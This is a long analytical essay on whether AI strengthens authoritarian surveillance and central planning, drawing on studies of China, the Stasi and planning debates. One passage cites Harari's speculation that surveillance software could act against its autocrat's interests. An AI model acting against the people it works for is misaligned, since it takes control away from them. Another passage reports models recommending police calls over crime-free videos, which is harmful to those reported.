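Both methods measure what officials record, so staff can satisfy them by doing easy volunteer work or making up a report. IJOP's app can record that an officer submitted an answer, but not whether the answer is true. If his score depends on how many tasks he completes, he also has a reason not to spend time checking properly.

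AI could make some of this deception harder. A supervisor's software could compare the officer's location with the address he claims to have visited, or flag that he gave the same explanation for 40 households. It would help much less against an officer who visits the house and then lies about what he saw.

Closer supervision of officials could reduce abuse as well as increase repression, because some officials use surveillance for private purposes. R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity* describes a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, accused of using a number plate database to find his mistress's car and follow her. The Institute for Justice, an American legal group, found 28 similar cases elsewhere. A system that checked every search could have caught such officers, but in an autocracy it could also catch an officer who warned a dissident.

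### Soldiers and police who refuse orders

An official who openly refuses an order is more dangerous to a ruler than one who shirks. Thomson describes how communist leaders in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956 called in Soviet troops against mass opposition because they feared their own forces would refuse to suppress it.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed. The soldier backed down, and the troops did not fire on the people resisting. Tokson argues that automated forces would have followed their orders.

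Amodei argues that autocracies in general need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

A smaller staff also makes secrets easier to keep. If each person has a probability w of exposing an abuse in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

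1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

With w at 0.1 per cent, a leak is almost certain among the Stasi's 91,015 employees. The chance is 63 per cent among 1,000 people and 1 per cent among ten. These figures assume that each person decides independently. In practice, people watch what their colleagues do and what happens to those who speak out, so an arrest may silence a whole office or a resignation may encourage others to speak out.

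Human officials restrain the state only if they use their judgement. An officer who approves every flag without reading it is no more of a restraint than software would be. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including IJOP, in countries from the United States to China, and found that weak compliance by users could nullify human oversight.

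### What would change if machines replaced officials

Human officials may get tired, fear their neighbours or claim to have visited a house when they haven't. Language models avoid these problems, but they can apply rules inconsistently. The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance* describes a 2024 study in which researchers at MIT and Penn State tested models on home surveillance videos. Some models recommended calling the police when the video showed no crime, and the models often disagreed about the same video. Newer models probably do better, but a ruler who replaced officials with them would still face errors that are harder to predict than an official's failings.

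AI systems can also refuse requests, as Claude did with some of those from the Iranian units. Anthropic then acted somewhat like a whistleblower by publishing its findings. This protection disappears when a government runs an open model on its own computers. Tokson and Amodei are therefore right about systems that a state fully controls, but not about all the AI that states use today.

Physical force is the hardest part of state control to automate. According to Tokson, some Chinese police robots can recognise a wanted person and follow them until officers arrive, while others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. In 2025 he wrote that semi-autonomous police robots were at an early stage. Until such machines can search homes and hold prisoners, a government will still need thousands of willing officers to arrest thousands of people.

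Replacing officials with AI would also change whom a ruler has to fear. Stalin replaced one secret police chief after another because the agency that protected him could also overthrow him. Pei says China reduces this danger by dividing surveillance among police, universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies, so that no single agency has all the agents and information. A central AI system would combine that information, and the few engineers and administrators who ran it could become as dangerous to the ruler as a Stasi minister.

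Harari also argues, according to Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, that software powerful enough for total surveillance could sometimes act against the autocrat's interests. There is no known case of this, but a ruler who had given up most of his human officials would have few people left to correct the software if this happened.

### Pei's objection

Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance is above all labour-intensive. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he called labour and organisation the backbone of the system and said that technology has many blind spots. If he is right, the writers who fear AI are focusing on the less important part of the world's most developed surveillance state.

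Pei's main evidence is staffing. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, China would need 8.5 million secret police, yet its entire uniformed force has about 2 million officers. He concludes that the Party makes up the difference by relying on informants, neighbourhood committees and workplaces for much of the watching, mostly without pay. Special Party committees at every level of government coordinate them.

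Surveillance also requires people. The authorities keep two lists of people to watch, with between 7.3 and 12.7 million names, including repeat petitioners, former soldiers, members of banned religious groups and ethnic minorities. Officials and informants have to confirm where these people are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the legislature's annual session, the authorities may assign five people to watch one important target.

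Surveillance technology is also easier to avoid than a colleague who informs. Pei told Cheung that a mask or hat can defeat face recognition and that wrapping a phone in aluminium foil stops the police from tracking it. People can't take similar precautions against an informant they haven't identified. Pei therefore expects countries that buy Chinese equipment to gain some surveillance capability but much less control than China has, because they will lack the Communist Party's organisation.

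This argument has two weaknesses. Pei's figures come mainly from yearbooks, which cover informants but contain little about classified technical systems. He admits that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works, so labour may look more important than it is. His figures also show that most informants provide no information. They may still deter people who don't know which neighbour reports to the Party, but the network produces much less information than its size suggests.

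Neither informants nor cameras gave the government enough warning of the protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022, because most of the protesters were not on the watch lists. Many protesters wore masks to avoid face recognition but carried their phones. Location data let police quickly work out who had been there, but officers still had to visit those people themselves.

### Does evidence from 2026 weaken the objection?

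The evidence from 2026 weakens Pei's argument most where the work is reading and writing, as at the Chinese religious affairs desk that used Claude. About 97 per cent of what Pei's informants report concerns public opinion and social conditions. A model could gather much of this from posts and messages every day, without relying on millions of reluctant volunteers. But people who know the state reads their messages may write less honestly, and an informant can still hear what they say aloud.

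AI could also help with what Pei considers the system's biggest weakness, its inability to foresee threats from people it is not already watching. A model that read everyone's messages might detect a protest forming among people with no police record. None of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed in 2026 did this for a whole population. They mostly targeted known groups or searched selected accounts.

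Other evidence supports Pei. The Chinese operations against critics that OpenAI described in February 2026 still needed hundreds of people despite using AI. Grid workers also do many things that a language model cannot, such as calming a quarrel, inspecting a shop or finding out who has moved into an empty flat. Neither company's reports show that China has reduced the number of grid workers or informants.

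Mali is a test of Pei's claim about countries without a Communist Party. One consultant built its phone surveillance platform with Claude, so a state no longer needs a large organisation to collect and search its population's calls. This is a bigger gain than one would expect from Pei's argument. But there is no evidence that Mali's government now controls daily life as closely as China's does.

Pei also warned that a long economic slump could overwhelm the Chinese system by doubling the share of the population that needs watching, from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Having a model read the messages of the extra 14 million people would cost about $15 million a year, while assigning five people to watch each of them on sensitive dates would take 70 million people.

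## Whether a central authority can know enough to plan and rule

A government can record almost everything people do without finding out what they think of the government or what they need. A revolt may surprise a ruler who misjudges opinion, and a planner who misjudges needs will order too much of some goods and too little of others. AI may help with both problems, but its limits are different for each.

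### Why fear spoils a ruler's information

People who fear punishment often claim to support a government they dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. It creates the dictator's dilemma: the more a ruler punishes critics, the less he learns about what everyone else thinks. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) explains that rulers suppress criticism to stop opponents from organising, but also want to know how angry people are, which requires people to speak honestly.

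Suppose 10 per cent of a city's residents oppose the government and one in five of them says so online, so officials see complaints from 2 per cent of residents. After years of arrests, opposition has grown to 40 per cent, but only one opponent in 20 still dares to complain. Officials again see complaints from 2 per cent and may conclude that nothing has changed.

Hidden anger is dangerous for a ruler because a small protest can spread quickly once people discover that others share their views. Farrell's examples are East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and Tunisia before the Arab Spring. Some governments therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. Meritown deducts points for petitioning, which discourages people from reporting problems the authorities may need to hear about. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues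 that large autocracies in particular may need some uncensored information from institutions independent of the government.

### AI trained on what frightened people write

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested whether AI gets around the dilemma. He took 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Such a model learns to recognise sensitive content from earlier posts, so it has little to learn from if people have stopped posting such content.

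Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the model became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. The abstract of his 2023 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), adds that accuracy fell further in crises, when people reveal what they really think. The software therefore helps censors least during crises, when they need it most.

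More data from the same censored sources hardly improved the model, but posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who could write more freely, improved it significantly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that these foreign posts are of limited use, and that users in China keep inventing new puns and euphemisms to evade detection.

Yang's experiment measured how well software censors posts, not how well a ruler understands public opinion, though both are harder when people keep their views to themselves. His results may also understate how well current language models would perform, since these are trained on text from many countries, including the kind of uncensored writing that helped in his test.

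Even so, much of the Chinese text available for training comes from a controlled internet. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China (Yang, 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*), and the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese-language Wikipedia. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used, on each encyclopedia. The two sets of embeddings linked very different adjectives to subjects such as democracy, equality and historical events in China.

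Similar distortions affect chatbots. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that state-controlled media shape the models' answers through their training data. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of 6,051 prompts covering 37 countries, in which models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when researchers asked in the country's main language than when they asked in English. An official who asks such a model what citizens think of the government may get back some of the government's own propaganda.

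### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information, a weakness of 20th-century dictatorships, into an advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue nearly the opposite. They say that officials will falsify the figures their careers depend on, and that a model trained on those figures will give bad advice. When the government acts on that advice, its actions produce new data that seem to confirm the original mistake.

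Police who distrust one of two equally discontented towns might search 900 phones there and only 100 in the other. If 5 per cent of phones in both towns contain forbidden material, they will find 45 cases in the first town and five in the second. Software that counts cases will then rate the first town nine times as risky. If police divide their next 1,000 searches in the same proportion, they will get the same result. Comparing the share of searches that found something would reveal the error, but an official may not want to tell a minister that his suspicions are unfounded.

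Democracies have this problem too, as MiDAS and Robodebt show, but their journalists, courts and opposition parties have more freedom to expose it. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims". Yang's experiment supports the claim that repression damages the data, but it did not test whether rulers then make worse decisions.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) adds that citizens change their behaviour once they learn which signals the police look for. They use code words, switch to private chats or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on last month's behaviour soon becomes outdated. The companies that sell surveillance software also have a reason to overstate its reliability.

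They conclude that better AI can't remove the trade-off between flagging innocent people and missing real opponents. This is correct, but a more accurate model can reduce both kinds of error, so the trade-off may become much less severe even though it never disappears.

### What sensors and private messages reveal

The main reply to the dictator's dilemma is that a modern state no longer depends on what people say in public. Phones record where people go, payment apps record what they buy, and private messages contain opinions they would not post publicly. Conduct is also harder to fake than opinion. A man can praise the government online in ten seconds, but to hide weekly visits to a banned church, he must leave his phone at home and avoid cameras every time.

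The reply works well when police want to know what a particular person did, as their use of location data after the protests of late 2022 showed. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but consider it far less reliable for finding dangerous people among millions of ordinary citizens.

Conduct is much weaker evidence of what people believe. When visits to one mosque in Urumqi fell by 96 per cent, a camera at the door could have counted the remaining worshippers perfectly, but an official who treated that count as a measure of faith would have concluded that nearly everyone had stopped believing.

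Private messages are better evidence of opinion, but only while people think they are private. Whenever someone is arrested over a message, their friends learn to be careful, and former residents of Xinjiang said they had stopped discussing anything important by phone. To keep people writing candidly, the state would have to read their messages without visibly punishing anyone for the contents. Language models make this affordable, so they may help a restrained autocrat understand public opinion much more than they help a brutal one.

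### Hayek, Lange and the calculation debate

In the socialist calculation debate, which Ludwig von Mises began in 1920, economists argued over whether a government could run an economy without private ownership of factories and machines. Mises thought it could not, because without real markets for them, nobody would know what they were worth. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising a good's price when it ran short and lowering it when unsold stock piled up.

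In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek questioned where a central planner would get its data. Much of what matters in an economy is known only to people on the spot. A shipper, for example, may know that a lorry will return half empty. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and some of it is hard to put into words. Hayek described it as knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*

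Hayek thought prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a manufacturer on another continent uses less. The manufacturer doesn't need to know about the mine, and nobody has to tell a planning board how easily each factory could switch to another metal.

Lange later argued, in a 1967 essay called *The Computer and the Market*, that a computer could now solve the equations for prices in less than a second, which made the market look like an old-fashioned calculating device. But this answers only part of Hayek's objection, because someone still has to collect the data the computer needs, including local facts such as which lorry is half empty.

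### OGAS and Cybersyn

Two socialist governments explored how computers could help them plan. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, a Soviet computer scientist in Kyiv, proposed a national network later known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. It would have connected factories to regional computer centres and a main centre in Moscow, so that planners could follow production as it happened. The Soviet leadership declined to fund the full network in 1970, after rival agencies fought over who would control it. Ministries built separate systems instead.

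Even a complete network would have carried only the figures that managers chose to enter, and Soviet managers had good reason to hide spare capacity, since admitting to it could bring a higher target. Planners already struggled with the data they had. *Optimizing things in the USSR* cites a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent on modelling.

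Chile's Cybersyn was more modest. From 1971 the British management consultant Stafford Beer helped Salvador Allende's government design the system for its newly nationalised industries. Factories sent production figures by telex, a network of typewriters, to a computer in Santiago that checked them for unusual changes. The system was supposed to warn the factory first, and more senior managers would step in only if the factory did not solve the problem.

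When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex machines to find out where goods were short and to direct the lorries that were still running. The project ended after the military coup of September 1973. It had never been fully operational, so it can't show whether computerised planning works. Its success during the strike came more from people who knew local conditions exchanging messages quickly than from central calculation, which fits Hayek's argument better than Lange's.

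### How much computing a plan needs

If a planner somehow obtained all the data, the usual method for finding the best plan would be linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped invent. It chooses quantities that maximise a weighted total without exceeding any limit. A factory with a fixed supply of cotton and labour could use it to decide how many sheets and towels to make.

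The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long this would take for a whole economy. For the best methods he considered, the number of arithmetic steps is at most proportional to

(m + n)¹·⁵ × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If m grows in proportion to n, the number of steps grows roughly as n³·⁵. Planning 1,000 times as many quantities then takes about 30 billion times as long.

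The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities to plan, and the same computer would take about 1,000 years.

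A state would not use a desktop, so the table includes a machine a million times faster. It also shows what happens if the plan must specify 1,000 delivery dates.

| Quantities in the plan | Shalizi's desktop | A machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 second | Almost instant |
| 12 billion (1,000 locations) | 1,000 years | 9 hours |
| 12 trillion (1,000 locations and 1,000 dates) | 32 trillion years | 32 million years |

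Faster hardware can make it feasible to compute the plan that Shalizi estimated would take 1,000 years, provided that the machine can divide the work efficiently among its processors. Faster hardware won't be enough if planners also want much more detail.

Better mathematics could help more, depending on what it improves. A method for linear programming is "strongly polynomial" if the number of arithmetic steps it takes has a limit that depends on the number of quantities and constraints, but not on how many digits the figures have.

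That property would not by itself change Shalizi's estimate. Precision enters his formula only through a logarithm, so it adds little to the time. The number of quantities, n, matters far more, and a strongly polynomial method may still need more than n³·⁵ steps. If the steps grew only as n²·⁵, Shalizi's desktop would need at most about a year, instead of 1,000, to compute the plan with 12 billion quantities.

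The formula also gives an upper limit on the computing time for any linear programming problem, and planning an economy may take less. Shalizi doubted this because every industry competes for the same labour, so the problem can't be split into separate parts. But most products use only a few of the other 12 million, and software can use that to solve the problem faster even if every product needs workers. Computing time is probably the weakest of his objections today.

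Shalizi's other objections don't depend on the speed of the computer. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a large fixed cost however few passengers it carries. Linear programming can't represent such costs, and methods that can are generally much slower. People will also lie to planners about what they have and what they can make, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical way to deal with this.

Planners must also decide what to maximise. They need a relative value for each of millions of goods, so that they can choose, for example, between more towels and more nappies. A dictator can't solve this problem by using their own preferences, because one person has no real preferences about most goods. A language model could now suggest millions of values quickly, but someone would still have to decide whose wishes the values should reflect.

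Markets respond only to wishes that people can pay for, so they can let poor people starve while serving the whims of the wealthy. Shalizi therefore does not conclude that markets should decide everything. But producers learn from sales what people will buy, and he knows of no alternative that provides such rich feedback.

### Can AI collect the shopkeeper's knowledge?

Hayek assumed that local knowledge has to stay with local people. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this assumption. It can turn know-how into data, for example by learning from recordings of how skilled employees work. It also lets a central office process far more information than human managers could. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now work this out centrally from sales data.

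Their economic model compares two ways to run a company with many branches. If headquarters owns the branches, it can coordinate them. If the managers own their branches, they have more reason to learn about their own area, because they can still profit from that knowledge if they fall out with headquarters. When local knowledge can't be transferred, ownership by the managers is always better in the model.

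Once headquarters can obtain the knowledge, the answer depends on how much coordination is worth. Let N be the number of branches and K the number that headquarters can keep track of. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve alone. If the branches are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

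λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 25 cafés, coordination has to make effort at least 4.8 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the figure falls to 1.2.

Some companies centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This fits the model, but mergers and many other changes also contributed, so it is weak evidence about AI.

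Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three things that could keep decisions local. AI may fail to capture some knowledge, especially about rare situations, unusual tastes and things people sense on the spot. Even if machines make every decision, communication takes time, so a distant controller may react too late. Laws and public preferences can also prevent centralisation, through competition rules, privacy rules or a requirement that a human judge pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the limits on what AI can know and process to affect a shrinking share of the economy.

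The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from the centre to individuals. For example, if AI gives a café owner the marketing and supply-chain skills of a chain's headquarters, she may not need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that the model justifies conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Which effect is stronger will depend partly on whether powerful AI stays widely available.

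Goldfarb is right to be cautious about applying the model to whole economies. Walmart plans a great deal internally, but it buys from suppliers at market prices, and its customers can shop elsewhere. Its profits and losses show whether its plans work. A government that planned everything would have no such outside check. An old joke, recalled by a reader commenting on Farrell's article, makes the point that a planned economy would still need a capitalist country somewhere to show what things cost. Yang's censorship model similarly depended on foreign Twitter users.

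### Why control is easier than planning

Controlling behaviour usually requires less knowledge than planning an economy. A planning state must decide what to produce, where to send it and which materials to use, while a state that wants to control behaviour can usually forbid certain acts and look for breaches. A city that wants to stop petitioners, for example, doesn't need to know how every resident should spend the day.

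Control also tolerates missing information much better than economic planning does. Police who catch one petitioner in ten may frighten many of the others into staying at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "panopticon bluff" for a state's habit of exaggerating what its AI can see, so that people obey because someone might be watching. Bluffing can't make up for gaps in a production plan, because a tractor factory that receives only nine-tenths of the types of part it needs may not finish a single tractor.

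The two tasks also differ in who suffers from mistakes. When police detain an innocent man, most of the harm falls on him and his family, and officials may even record the arrest as a success. But if planners order the wrong bearings, factories that depend on the order stop work and the state loses output it needs for its own goals, however loyal everyone is.

A state can therefore control behaviour while leaving most economic decisions to markets. China has largely done this since it began its market reforms in the late 1970s. The political scientist Jennifer Lind calls the strategy "smart authoritarianism", which Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Rise of Smart Authoritarianism in China* describes as preserving political dominance while minimising the economic damage of repression. Social credit fits this strategy because the judgment defaulter list helps private lenders recover their money,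 and regulators use the new company grades to choose which firms to inspect while leaving production decisions to the firms.

The market helps with surveillance because people leave records when they shop, travel and pay bills. But the state can't completely separate political control from the economy. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* notes that censorship always has an economic cost because it makes information more expensive. If censors delete posts about a failing bank to prevent a protest, businesses that might have moved their money will also miss the warning.

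## Measured effects on protest, behaviour and the survival of regimes

The effect of surveillance is hard to measure because governments put cameras where they expect trouble. A city with many cameras may have more protests than a city with few, even if the cameras prevent some. The best studies therefore use differences in surveillance that have little to do with how rebellious a place already was.

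### Face recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy face recognition, and whether these purchases reduce later unrest. They took 9,267 local events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, and matched them with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with face recognition companies. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

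Police bought more AI after unrest. When a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, had 18.5 more events of unrest, AI purchases rose by about 0.7 contracts in the next quarter. That is a rise of 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much a figure typically varies) for each standard deviation of unrest. Police forces that had bought AI also hired fewer people a year later and gave more of their recruits desk jobs.

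A growing city might have both more unrest and more money for technology, so the researchers also made an estimate using only unrest that the weather had made more likely. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. But the calculation splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24. Police probably buy face recognition in response to unrest, but the size of the response is uncertain.

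To test whether the purchases work, the researchers used 18 weather measures, along with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, to calculate how favourable conditions were for unrest. They then checked whether equally favourable conditions produced less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI. Their main estimate is

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

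Here A is how far the police's stock of AI is above average, and everything is in standard deviations. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, so the software seems to matter.

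The weather is close to random, but police AI is not spread randomly across prefectures, and those with more of it may also have harsher policing or better-organised officials. As a check, the researchers looked at AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools and found that it did not clearly reduce unrest. But the estimates for both kinds of AI are so imprecise that the difference between them could be chance. The main result also misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance in two of its four versions.

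Censorship could distort the results too, if places with more police AI also suppress more news. The researchers reply that censors generally tolerate reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats. The study is fairly good evidence that face recognition reduces local unrest. It does not show that AI keeps the Communist Party in power, and Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

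### From buying support to making arrests

A government can also prevent protest by spending on public services. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators do this partly because they cannot tell determined opponents from people who are only mildly discontented. Public services keep the mildly discontented from protesting, which leaves the determined opponents with few followers. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the government can arrest them more easily. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

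Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that started before modern AI. Its first stage linked population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, ahead of roughly 280 others. Over the next two years, counties in the early group spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. In a comparison of budget categories, counties in the early group each spent on average about 29 million yuan more on security than expected, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere.

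The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. The number of known political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per county per year. The average across all counties was 0.13, so this was a large proportional increase, but it amounts to only about 63 more prisoners a year across the pilot counties. Such a small number fits Xu's theory of targeted arrests. The gap between pilot and other counties closed by 2017. The data cannot show whether this was because police had already arrested most dissidents or because dissidents had learned to hide.

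The evidence on arrests is more convincing than the evidence on welfare. Xu identified the early prefectures from a list of police bureaus that had won awards for completing the first stage, and successful bureaus might have got bigger budgets anyway. For the second stage, Xu used farm output as a sign of government support for agriculture. Grain output was 4.7 per cent lower than expected in the pilot counties, but counties that get street cameras may be urbanising faster. The numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not clearly change.

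Governments can also use ordinary software to punish opponents without arresting them. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela gave officials a searchable list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. Xu cites research showing that these voters' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

### What informants did to trust and income

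Surveillance can also damage a society long after it ends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares parts of East Germany where the Stasi had more or fewer informants. The Stasi may have recruited more people in places that were already unhappy, so a simple comparison would be misleading. But each Stasi district office chose its own strategy, while the central government decided almost everything else. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border were therefore similar in most respects but could have very different numbers of informants.

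The researchers compared these counties using surveys from after German reunification. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informants, which is more than a third of the average density, had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

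People in heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to be self-employed. Trust fell before incomes did, which fits the researchers' explanation that people who distrust others invest less in education and business. The published version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), also finds lasting damage to trust. The border method is strong, but it depends on there being no other policy differences at the district borders.

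Cameras and software may not cause these harms. East Germans who discovered an informant often learned that a friend or colleague had betrayed them, and surveillance by camera involves no such betrayal. If digital surveillance does less damage to trust, AI would let a government avoid one of the main drawbacks of using informants.

### Chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful or harmless activities because they fear the consequences of being watched. Xu's later research, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), finds that both human and digital surveillance make people in China less likely to take part in politics. Xu tested this in an experiment and supported the result with a national survey and evidence from the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread quickly and without much resistance because it feels less intrusive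 than human surveillance.

Surveillance's effect on everyday behaviour may not last. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people follow routine rules more closely, partly because they start to watch themselves and one another. They add that people then get used to the cameras and revise their estimate of the risk.

Fear of being punished for political activity could last longer than fear of a fine, because people have fewer chances to test whether the threat is real. Someone who jaywalks past a camera 100 times without a fine learns that nobody is enforcing the rule. A would-be protester can't safely experiment in this way, because a single arrest may lead to the loss of a job or several years in prison.

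### Public approval of social credit

Surveys find that most Chinese people approve of social credit. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found high approval in several regions, especially among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit?* (2020) calls Kostka's survey the first on the topic. Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports almost 80 per cent support in opinion surveys.

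Social credit appeals to people in China partly because the country has had many food scandals, broken contracts and corrupt officials. People who distrust others are more likely to support it because they think it makes people behave better. The public may also know little about how officials use it against critics. At least ten local governments have rules for punishing petitioners or protesters through social credit. Yet in a study of 646 reports on the subject in major state media, only 2.8 per cent were at all negative, and only one sentence in one article concerned possible political repression.

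Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether this ignorance matters. In 2019 they randomly assigned 750 students at three universities to four groups. One group read about a use that maintains order, such as punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. Another read about a repressive use, such as punishing someone who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and a control group read about neither.

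Reading about repression lowered support by 12 per cent, or roughly 0.9 points from an average of 7.5 out of 10. The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Reading about public order made no difference, probably because the students had already heard that argument.

Even after learning about repression, the students on average still supported social credit. They attended elite universities, and the experiment measured their immediate reaction, so the effect on the general public could be larger or smaller, and it might fade. But the result shows that some of the approval depends on the government not telling people about repression.

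### Can people answer honestly under surveillance?

People who believe the state is watching them have a reason to give favourable answers in surveys. *Making the List*, a study by Nicholson and Huang, notes that 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents to a 2018 survey said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government.

Researchers can reduce the pressure with a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing their opinion on a sensitive subject. One group sees three harmless statements, and each person says how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group does the same with those three statements and a sensitive one, such as support for the country's leader. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

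Results from list experiments in China vary widely. Early ones found that people overstated their trust by about 4 percentage points, and Nicholson and Huang found a gap of 5 to 14 points. Two experiments in 2020 had about 2,000 respondents each. In the first, 94 per cent said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the list method put his support at 65 to 70 per cent. Nearly 40 per cent indirectly admitted that fear of repression kept them from protesting. These surveys were online, and some respondents may have worried that even giving a number could get them into trouble.

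If people exaggerate their support for social credit by 5 to 28 points, real approval is about 50 to 75 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because criticising a credit scheme is probably safer than criticising Xi.

People also seem to answer more candidly when a question is hypothetical. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, surveyed 4,507 people in China in 2023. Some read about a fictional character, Xiao Zhang, who discovers that the authorities are recording his payments, travel and chats. This made people view surveillance less favourably, but the effect was more than twice as large when they imagined being Xiao Zhang as when they answered about government policy in their own lives. The researchers suggest that people may censor their answers about real life or persuade themselves that their own situation is acceptable.

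Interviews by the same researchers show that opinions of surveillance depend heavily on who seems to be the target. One person saw no difference between being watched by cameras and by other people in the street. Another was disgusted that WeChat was monitoring private conversations. Someone asked about "surveillance" may therefore answer favourably because they are thinking of a camera at a junction.

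Every group in an experiment has some reason to flatter the government, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the overall level of approval. Fear could still affect the comparison, because students who have just read that officials punish critics have an extra reason to express support. The experiment with 750 students may therefore have underestimated how much opinion changed.

### Exports and African spending

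Selling to the police in China helps companies sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese face recognition firms. A firm became about three times as likely to start exporting after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had also released about 49 per cent more software, including products for private customers.

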